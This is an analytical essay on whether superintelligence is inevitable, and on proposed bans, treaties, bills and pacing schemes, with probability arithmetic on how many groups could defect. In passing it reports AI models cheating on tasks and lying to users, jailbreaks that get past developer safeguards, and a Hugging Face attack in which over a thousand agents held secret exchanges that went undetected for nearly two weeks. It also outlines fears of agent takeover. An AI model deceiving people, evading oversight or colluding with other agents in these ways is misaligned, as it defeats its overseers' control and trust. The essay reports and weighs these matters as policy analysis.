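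Some writers respect curiosity without claiming that it is unstoppable. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed that people give up certain lines of research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) replied that people foresee the effects of inventions too poorly to know which ones to give up. The columnist was wary of restricting "the natural human urge to probe our universe", but also wanted people to stay "ready to stop, when danger is imminent", which assumes that they can stop.

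### Simultaneous discovery

One argument, which does not depend on anyone's motives, is that different people often make the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz each worked out calculus, and four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, many at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. According to Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, the psychologist Dean Simonton later reanalysed the list and found that the inventors were more or less interchangeable.

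The sociologist Robert Merton took the idea furthest. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 hypothesis that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that several people make them independently. On this view, a discovery made only once needs a special explanation. Merton thought that other scientists would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken a good many of them. This is a strong reason to doubt that AI depends on any one person. If one of today's leading researchers had chosen another career, the field would probably be about where it is now.

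But Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that a discovery becomes inevitable only when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. He noted that historians usually don't know how many people worked on a problem and failed, so nobody knows how many scientists it takes to make success likely. If the number falls far enough, he wrote, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. Merton worried that funding bodies might prevent discoveries by accident when they cut "wasteful duplication". By the same reasoning, someone could try to prevent a discovery on purpose by reducing the number of scientists working on it.

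The historical record could omit many ripe problems that nobody solved. Suppose, for illustration, that a thousand problems are ripe for solution and that each attracts one successful solver on average, with chance determining the actual number. By the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for chance events of this kind, nobody would solve about 368 of the problems, one person would solve each of another 368, and two or more people would solve each of the remaining 264. A historian would count 632 discoveries, 42 percent of them multiples. That would look like powerful evidence of inevitability, even though more than a third of the problems had gone unsolved.

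### The completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He reasoned that neglect only delays a capability, because progress elsewhere may open an indirect route to it, or better instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

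The conjecture's condition is that science as a whole continues, which would still be true if governments banned only AI research. The conjecture therefore implies that such a ban would eventually fail. But Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology and never do so, even though science continued. A permanently successful prohibition of superintelligence would be an example of the second. The conjecture is true only if no such prohibition ever succeeds, so using it to prove that one is impossible would be circular.

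Bostrom's view also sets no dates, so a superintelligence built in either 2030 or 2630 would be consistent with it. He allowed that people could reach some capabilities sooner by funding them, and that they may obtain a capability and not use it. He thought the results might depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and culture they arrive in. His view is even compatible with a rerun of history in which the Industrial Revolution happens somewhere else, or never happens and invention proceeds slowly instead.

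### Competition

People usually point to competition to explain why a company could not pause this year, since curiosity and the very long run do not explain it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that powerful AI is so simple to make that it almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and computing power. If one company does not build it, he wrote, others will do so nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He could not see how anyone would persuade those countries to stop, given AI's economic and military value and the lack of any meaningful way to enforce an agreement. He also thought that the money at stake, which he put at trillions of dollars a year, made even the simplest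 rules hard to pass.

Amodei wrote that democracies could hold autocracies back for a few years by denying them chips and the equipment for making them. Democracies could then use some of that lead to build AI more carefully. In a footnote he remarked that export controls on chips "appear to mostly just work". He regarded the arrival of powerful AI as settled, but he thought governments could influence when it arrived in different countries and who had it first.

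Some steps in his argument are stronger than others. He heads a leading developer, so he is well placed to judge how quickly rivals would replace one company. His experience is less relevant to his doubt that anyone could persuade authoritarian governments, which is a judgement about diplomacy. He has also since called for a slowdown himself.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote *The future of AI is already written* for Mechanize, a start-up that hopes to replace all human workers with AI, as Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the valley floor.

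Those who argue that the search for knowledge cannot be stopped draw much of their evidence from simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same process for smelting aluminium in the same year, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran their first jet engines about a month apart. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, rectangular street grids, currency and tax officials. In AI, Barnett and his co-authors estimate that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

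People who make this case accept that governments have held back nuclear power and human cloning, but they think these examples are a poor guide to AI. Countries without nuclear power could burn coal or gas, and cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. When a technology promises a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else can supply, they expect that every attempt to stop its development will fail.

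Drago replies point by point in *Technocalvinism*, a title that refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God chose whom to save before they were born. He argues that societies often converge on the same inventions but that no law makes them do so. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, although they had plenty of forced labour that could have pushed carts. In the second century BC the Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. A gap of some 1,500 years would satisfy nearly everyone who wants to delay superintelligence, even though a defender of inevitability can answer that the machines did come back.

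Drago also objects that nobody could refute the claim once its defenders limit it to technologies with a decisive advantage. Whenever people did without a technology, the defenders could say that its advantage must not have been decisive. He is right about the danger, but they can avoid it by committing to a prediction in advance. Barnett and colleagues have done so for AI by predicting that any nation that rejects it will quickly fall far behind.

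Drago thinks the AI boom came from choices that were not commercially obvious. Google published the transformer, the design behind current language models. Donors who expected no return funded OpenAI as a non-profit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. He believes these choices brought general AI decades closer. That is hard to verify, and the two-year gap before GPT-4 suggests that developers quickly use whatever computing power they can get. But that amount depends on how much people choose to spend on chips.

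### Whether, when, by whom and in what form

A claim that superintelligence is inevitable may cover whether it will arrive, when, who will build it, and what form it will take. Evidence that it will arrive one day does not establish the other three.

Simultaneous inventions are evidence about timing only for cases where one inventor stops and others continue. If Bell had given up, the telephone would have arrived only slightly later, because Gray was still at work. This does not show how long the delay would have been if Gray and everyone else had given up too. The date of the hydrogen bomb could have varied much more, according to Oppenheimer's testimony in Polenberg's transcript. He said that with good ideas in 1945, and the will to use them, the United States might have had the bomb by about 1948. He doubted that it would have had one even in 1954 without the ideas of 1951. Barnett and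 his co-authors also accept that people can change the timing, since their essay ends by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable".

It is even less certain who will build superhuman machine intelligence. "Somebody will build it" is true whether the builder is an American company, a Chinese ministry, or an international laboratory not yet founded. Amodei would have no reason to want export controls if the winner were already settled.

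Barnett and colleagues make the most specific claim about form, arguing that AI that replaces workers will beat AI that assists them. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. This is a reasonable argument about what will sell in the long run, but a system that replaces workers could still be open or closed, and thoroughly tested or hardly tested at all. Their essay also notes that people wrote on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt, bamboo in China and bark paper in Mesoamerica, so the same capability can take different forms. Bostrom's conjecture is likewise about capabilities and doesn't specify which technology supplies them. For people who fear superintelligence, form may matter most, since it includes whether the system does what its makers intend.

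### How many groups could go ahead

The inevitability claim depends heavily on how many groups could build superintelligence. Goertzel told Big Think that nobody could halt AI because there are AI textbooks and computers everywhere in the world. Suppose that *n* groups are able to build superintelligence, and that each has probability *p* of going ahead despite a restriction. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

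| Chance that any one group goes ahead | 5 able groups | 20 able groups | 100 able groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Even if each group able to build superhuman machine intelligence is 99 percent likely to obey a restriction, someone will probably defy it with a hundred such groups, but probably not with only five.

Many groups have the textbooks and computers Goertzel mentions and could begin AI research, but far fewer could afford the chips to finish it. Skilled people are scarce too. According to Drago, Meta offered a single researcher a billion dollars and reportedly had to add another half a billion when the researcher refused. Nobody can confiscate an idea as simple as the recipe Amodei describes, but if its main ingredient is computing power, a group without chips cannot follow it.

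The number of capable groups today is therefore probably closer to five or twenty than to a hundred. Restriction would still be difficult because some of those groups belong to or are backed by rival powers, and a government that thinks its rival is cheating may be much more than 20 percent likely to go ahead. Limiting chips keeps *n* small, but *p* depends on whether each side believes the others are holding back.

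The chance that at least one group goes ahead grows with time, much as it grows with the number of groups. If each group has a 1 percent chance of going ahead in a given year, the chance that at least one of five groups does so is 5 percent in the first year, about 40 percent over ten years and 92 percent over fifty. This is why it is much easier to defend the claim that someone will go ahead eventually than the claim that someone will do so soon. The calculation assumes that the probabilities stay the same for fifty years, which nobody can know.

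Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg use almost the same arithmetic to explain what they call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several well-meaning groups could each release a new technology without the others' consent. Each estimates whether release would do more good than harm, and each may be mistaken. The most optimistic group then decides for everybody. If release would be harmful and each group has an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging it, the chance that at least one group releases it is 41 percent with five groups and 88 percent with twenty, even if none of them is reckless or especially curious. Bostrom and his co-authors concluded that a group should hesitate to act alone when others who could have acted have chosen not to, which is nearly the opposite of going ahead because someone else will.

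Real groups do not decide independently. They read the same research, the same accident may frighten them all, and a treaty may bind several at once. If every group always made the same choice, a 1 percent chance of each continuing would mean a 1 percent chance that any continued, whether there were five groups or a hundred. Rivalry can have the opposite effect, because the reward for being the only group to continue may grow when most have stopped, and this can tempt the others to carry on.

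If each of *n* groups has a true chance *p*, the overall chance lies between *p* and *n* times *p*, however the groups' decisions depend on one another. For five groups at 1 percent, it is between 1 and 5 percent. For a hundred groups, it could be anything from 1 percent to certainty. The answer therefore depends most on the assumption of independence when there are many groups, which is also when inevitability looks most convincing.

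A leader's choice can also change what its rivals do. In 1949 Oppenheimer's committee expected the Soviet Union to copy American work on the hydrogen bomb, as Oppenheimer believed it had done with the atomic bomb. This was one reason the committee did not want the United States to set the pace. By 1954 he thought the United States probably could not have prevented the Soviet Union from making progress on the weapon, but that any action in 1949 that could have done so would have been "a very good bet".

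### Data centres and cheaper algorithms

Curiosity can explain why people keep having the idea of superintelligence and why clever graduates want to work on it, but it does not fund the data centres. If a law removed the prospect of profit, researchers would be as curious as before but would have much less to experiment with. Particle physicists have been in this position. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator already under construction in Texas, largely because of its cost, even though physicists still wanted to know what it would find.

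Defenders of the curiosity argument have a good reply. As researchers find more efficient methods and engineers make better chips, developers can reach the same capability with less money. Suppose a superintelligence would cost $10 billion to build today and the cost halves every year. After ten years it would cost about $10 million, which a university could raise. The number of groups able to build it would grow from a handful to thousands, and even if each had only a tiny chance of going ahead, it would be nearly certain that one of them would. Bostrom had this process in mind when he wrote that a neglected technology may become easy enough for a tiny effort to succeed. Falling costs are a serious problem for anyone who expects a limit on computing power to hold forever.

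But developers find many of the savings by running experiments on large numbers of chips, so a restriction on frontier research would probably slow the fall in cost. Merton's condition applies here too, since fewer investigators would be looking for savings. Governments could also lower the permitted amount of computing power as methods improved, though they would then have to inspect more and more ordinary computers, which the public might eventually refuse to accept. Supporters of a restriction would gain ten years of delay even if every such measure then failed.

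Publishing methods and weights also increases the number of groups that can develop AI, because it spares them much of the cost. People who support open research because they believe AI can't be stopped are therefore supporting a policy that makes it harder to stop.

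## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

In the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed giving up certain lines of research. He called the idea relinquishment in his essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". A country that wants nuclear weapons needs rare materials and large factories, which other countries can look for. Joy feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included machines more intelligent than people, would one day let small groups do as much damage with knowledge alone. The products of these technologies might also copy themselves, so a single mistake could spread. He concluded that controlling equipment would not be enough and that people would have to limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

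He took the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as his models. He wanted inspections on a much larger scale than those treaties required, and a code of ethics, like the oath doctors take, that would encourage scientists to report dangerous work. He accepted that inspections would intrude on privacy and trade secrets.

People who want to ban superintelligence today have an easier task than Joy did, because a frontier model requires thousands of specialised chips, which are about as hard to hide as a uranium plant. But they fear that further research will remove this requirement and lead to the situation Joy described.

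### Why nobody may build it yet

The present argument for a ban has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.
2. If people lost control of one, they could not undo the mistake.
3. An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone, whoever built it.
4. So nobody should build one until people know how to control it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the bleakest case for prohibition in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that anyone who builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques will cause human extinction. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares now heads, have drafted a treaty to prevent this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).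 They think even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be reason enough for such a treaty, since governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry.

The claim that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence has the most evidence. An automated process sets a model's weights, and nobody can say with certainty why the model made a particular choice. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still trick frontier models into giving answers their developers tried to block, and that models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite efforts to stop them. If developers can't solve these problems, they are probably not on course to control something far more capable. The attack on Hugging Face is further evidence. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*,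 more than 1,000 OpenAI agents took part in secret exchanges, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

Some AI companies hope that AI systems will do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the safety problem, and that any able to solve it may already be dangerous. That is a good reason not to rely on the plan, but it doesn't show that the plan will fail, because an AI might be excellent at safety research and still be unable to take over the world.

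The claim that failure would be permanent is more speculative. People usually make a technology safe by learning from its accidents, which they could not do if the first serious accident left them powerless. But they would be powerless only if the system could defeat every attempt to stop it, and optimists such as Yann LeCun doubt that it could.

If nobody can control a superintelligence or recover from losing control of it, one developer's caution gives no protection when another is careless. Scher and his co-authors estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want a ban that covers every country.

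The premises support a ban only while they remain true. Someone who wants a permanent ban needs a further reason, for example that people should never give a machine so much power, even if it behaves well.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in" (quoted in Scher et al.). Unlike the 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause, the statement sets no end date.

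Tens of thousands of people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who developed some of the methods behind current AI, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, also signed. So many people from opposing political camps rarely support the same proposal, though they would find it harder to agree on a law than on a single sentence.

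The scientific condition would be hard to meet. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The rest gave a lower chance, so there was no consensus on the danger either. The Statement also does not specify who would judge when scientists agree or when the public has accepted the risk. A few researchers might keep a ban in place by continuing to object, or a government that wanted to end it might declare the experts satisfied.

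### What a treaty would forbid

Scher and his co-authors describe how such a prohibition could work. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on an executive council, which other powerful countries could later join. A technical body would run the inspections, and the United States and China could also gather their own evidence, since neither would trust the other's word.

The limits depend on the size of a training run, which is the computation that sets a model's weights. Runs of fewer than 10^22 arithmetic operations would need no permission. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and the coalition would monitor them. The agreement would ban anything larger. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so no one could train another model on that scale, although people could keep using existing ones. Scher and colleagues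 chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a run would have to be to produce a dangerous system.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the owners were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, but the coalition would try to develop tamper-resistant devices that could do some of the checking.

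With the limit of 16 chips, a cheat using one small, hidden set would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and break the monitoring rule, but about two years to reach the absolute limit of 10^24. This rough estimate assumes that each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, about half its rated speed at low precision. Someone who linked many such sets could go faster, so inspectors would also have to look for chips spread over several sites.

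If a country refused to join or broke the rules, the coalition would begin with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions. Scher and colleagues would let members go further and disrupt a dangerous project, which they compare to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. Governments have bombed reactors and sabotaged centrifuges to stop nuclear programmes, so the treaty could lead to war. Its supporters have to argue that the risk of war is smaller than the risk from superintelligence.

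The agreement might last for decades. Before lifting it, governments might want a field of safety research with years of success, protection against misuse, and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. Scher and his co-authors admit that a halt would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead, and that secrets might leak through inspections.

They also concede that governments do not yet have the political will to agree to it. They suggest starting with measures that build confidence and make AI work more transparent, then adding restrictions, as countries have often done with arms control. But they warn against waiting, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one. A staged approach is more likely to win support, but the later restrictions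 may come too late to be sufficient.

If existing models can do AI research, a treaty that leaves people free to run them allows research to continue. This problem has become more pressing since 2025, when Scher and colleagues thought their limits would be technically sufficient then but warned that progress could weaken them. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November 2026 that AI development might soon involve few people or none, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

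### Why the ban would cover research

More efficient methods would gradually undermine any limit on computing power, so the draft agreement also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. On that trend, after two years of progress, 16 hidden chips could match today's 10^24-operation run in about 80 days. After four years, they could match it in nine days.

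A sudden breakthrough would be worse because inspectors would have no time to prepare. By the same estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might also find a completely different approach that needs few chips.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the same reasons in *Why a research ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. They describe better algorithms and better hardware as "two horses drawing the same cart off a cliff", and want governments to make it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms. They concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some may share results through underground networks. But they expect a ban to deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all companies, and think police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest.

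The figure of 99.9 percent is a guess, but a ban could work even if it were somewhat less effective. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. If there are 20,000 and one in a thousand defies the law, 20 people will continue. Even if one in a hundred does, those 200 people would make progress much more slowly than today's companies, because they would have no university posts, no legal market and few chips. A secret government-backed programme would be a greater threat, since its researchers would have money and protection from the police.

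Under the draft agreement, inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Research on narrow systems, such as software for self-driving cars, could continue. The line between permitted and restricted research might be hard to draw, because a method that makes one kind of model cheaper to train often works on others. Scher and colleagues expect little harm to other sciences, but accept that the restriction may have to be fairly broad within AI.

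### Surveillance and state power

Critics object that governments could enforce such rules only by watching everybody. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, also on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments already ban dangerous technologies, including chemical weapons, without becoming totalitarian. They argue that a ban today could focus on data centres and would intrude on ordinary people no more than controls on nuclear technology do. The ban would also apply to governments, so they would not gain a superintelligence of their own.

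This is a fair answer for now, but it depends on acting early. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that meaningful AI development might be possible on a laptop in ten years if research continues. A government that started enforcing a ban then would have to either search private computers or accept a danger it had called intolerable. Even an early ban would take some freedom from researchers, because the authorities would want to know what they were working on.

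Scher and colleagues admit that a government could misuse central control of AI chips or its records on researchers. But they argue that an unrestricted race is more likely to end in tyranny, because perhaps one to ten people would control a company's superintelligence. This argument works only against people who think superintelligence can be controlled. If nobody can control it, as Scher and colleagues believe, the company's leaders would lose power along with everyone else. Still, anyone confident that developers can control superintelligence has to explain who would control the developers.

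### The cures that might not come

A ban would also delay medical treatments that a superintelligence might discover. Supporters say they would allow narrow AI for medicine, and that people could keep using existing models. This would preserve some of the benefits. But the AI systems that have solved many mathematical problems in 2026 are mostly general, and a limit set below the size of today's frontier models would stop their successors.

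Bostrom observes that almost 1 percent of the population dies each year. Suppose, as an extreme case, that superintelligence would end all death from disease and old age as soon as it arrived. Each year of delay would then result in the deaths of nearly 1 percent of the people alive now, so it would be worthwhile for them only if it reduced the chance of extinction by about one percentage point. A ten-year halt would have to reduce it by nearly ten points. If the risk is 10 percent, that halt would have to remove almost all of it, and a halt of several decades would cause more deaths among people alive now than it could prevent.

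Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that no system could cure everything on arrival, because doctors would still have to test the treatments and deliver them. If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of deaths, a ten-year halt would need to cut the risk of extinction by only about one percentage point to save as many lives as it lost. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from living, whereas if people die waiting for a cure, others can still find it. Yudkowsky and Soares also think the risk of extinction is far above 10 percent.

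A 10 percent risk therefore does not by itself justify a halt of any length. Scher and colleagues accept something like this when they advise governments to weigh the risks and benefits of different lengths of pause. They want the agreement to permit a long halt in case the safety problem proves hard, but governments could end it sooner.

### Two bills

Lawmakers in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence in September 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced his on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and this report takes its terms from the group's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). MeriTalk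 gives the date as 3 September, which is when Sanders and Casar announced the bill. The senator's office described it then as "forthcoming".

| | Sobel's bill (UK) | Sanders and Casar's bill (US) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security by overcoming the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
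| What else it restricts | Automated AI research, and gains in dangerous skills such as hacking and manipulation | Work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new department has set rules |
| Main powers | Inspections, tests of AI systems, and orders to suspend work | Review of plans before development, and approval before release |
| Maximum penalties | Life in prison; for companies, £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | 20 years in prison; for companies, dissolution |
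| International duty | Seek a worldwide ban and hold ministerial meetings twice a year | Pursue agreements to ban superintelligence, with export controls as one tool |

Jerry Kaplan's objection that a ban has no clear object applies more strongly to the American bill. The first summary, which Sanders and Casar published as *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. That might have included models already on sale. The bill they introduced had a narrower definition, which required a system to exceed people across most domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. But someone still has to decide what counts as a domain. An AI that outperforms people at mathematics would exceed them in one domain if officials treat mathematics as a single domain, and in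 twenty if they divide it into twenty. The problem is serious because the law could send people to prison, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that don't make clear what they forbid.

Sobel's bill defines the systems it covers by what they could do to the state, which avoids the need to measure intelligence. However, inspectors have no safe way to find out whether an AI could overcome the army. The definition might also cover a powerful hacking program that was good at nothing else.

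Both bills therefore rely on warning signs that officials can test for. ControlAI's draft lists hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, and counts a skill only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. Inspectors could bar the company from watching their tests, so that it could not learn how to pass. Ministers could also issue renewable emergency orders of up to six months, even to a company that had broken no rule. The American bill would ban systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as helping to design nuclear weapons, deceiving people or modifying their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

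These tests make a ban easier to enforce, but they extend it well beyond superintelligence. Current models already deceive people sometimes. Under ControlAI's draft, a developer who set out to improve an AI's ability to hack on its own could face life in prison, and good intentions would be no defence. The draft would also require precautions against skills that are harmless in themselves but likely to improve a dangerous one, which might well include programming. Supporters can defend this as a safety margin, but it would be misleading to tell voters that such a law would affect only machines that don't yet exist.

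Neither bill could stop superintelligence by itself. Sobel's would not apply to work done wholly outside the United Kingdom, so a company could move its training abroad. The American bill would have a larger effect because so many leading developers are American, but critics fear that it would let China take the lead. Casar told reporters that some in the technology industry oppose a compulsory pause without an international agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that Sanders compares the task to the nuclear treaty Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. That comparison supports negotiation, but Reagan did not disarm before he had a treaty.

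### What became of them

The American bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee after the November elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders intends to revive his in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. In a Senate speech on 2 December, he said AI might turn out well without new laws but that he "would be rather safe than sorry", as Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports. President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, could veto the bill.

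Both the industry and its critics are divided over the American bill. A researcher on OpenAI's safety team and an engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed it. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the bill's sponsors but wanted a more measured approach.

In Britain more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, wrote to Burnham in support of Sobel's bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. It was exploring narrower measures against threats to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). When the government rejected a separate proposal for emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centres, the Cabinet Office said that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing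 or misusing AI elsewhere (Mondaq, 2026). The same reasoning would count against a purely British ban, but it has less force against the bill's requirement to seek a worldwide one.

Parliament had scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November, but MPs probably did not debate it that day. On 18 November, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a forthcoming debate led by another MP as the first on the subject. The bill had little chance without government support anyway, since private members' bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

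Sobel also wanted to make the government confront the threat and put it on the agenda of the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Burnham has since moved somewhat closer to Sobel's position. On 30 November he said that people must always keep control of AI, and he hopes to reach an international agreement on AI safety, a "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency. If countries took the principle of human control literally, they could not allow anyone to build superintelligence until someone had learned to control it, which is close to the ban his government refused to support.

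## The case for slowing down under outside inspection

Supporters of pacing want companies to keep building more capable AI, but more slowly and with outside inspectors working among their staff. The best-known supporter, Amodei, runs one of these companies. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, though he expected progress to still seem fast. He asked developers to take the time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it, but he did not ask anyone to halt training or technical progress.

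### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared that this recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face, which did little damage but alarmed him. He argued that an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could have caused a catastrophe, and he worried that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

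METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has since found that progress did speed up, at least at Anthropic. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up came from AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Amodei's forecast about the internet is much more speculative.

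He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because he thought developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that year, he said, could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared using them to study the dangers of later models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believed that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. He may be right about laboratory research, but governments could have used a pause in 2023 to set up the inspections and safety standards he now wants, which did not require capable models.

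### Three steps, and how much time they could gain

Amodei proposed that each frontier company first give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees. The evaluators would check that the company kept its promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. He immediately committed Anthropic to this step, since rivals have little reason to trust a promise to slow down that nobody can verify. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support because some such agreements raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

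According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support. President Trump rejected the idea, and China's state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

Without China's participation, the plan might not gain the time he wants. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his warning that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, which he puts at rarely more than six to 12 months. By his figures, companies in democracies would use up their whole lead to gain one year, and could not gain two unless China slowed as well.

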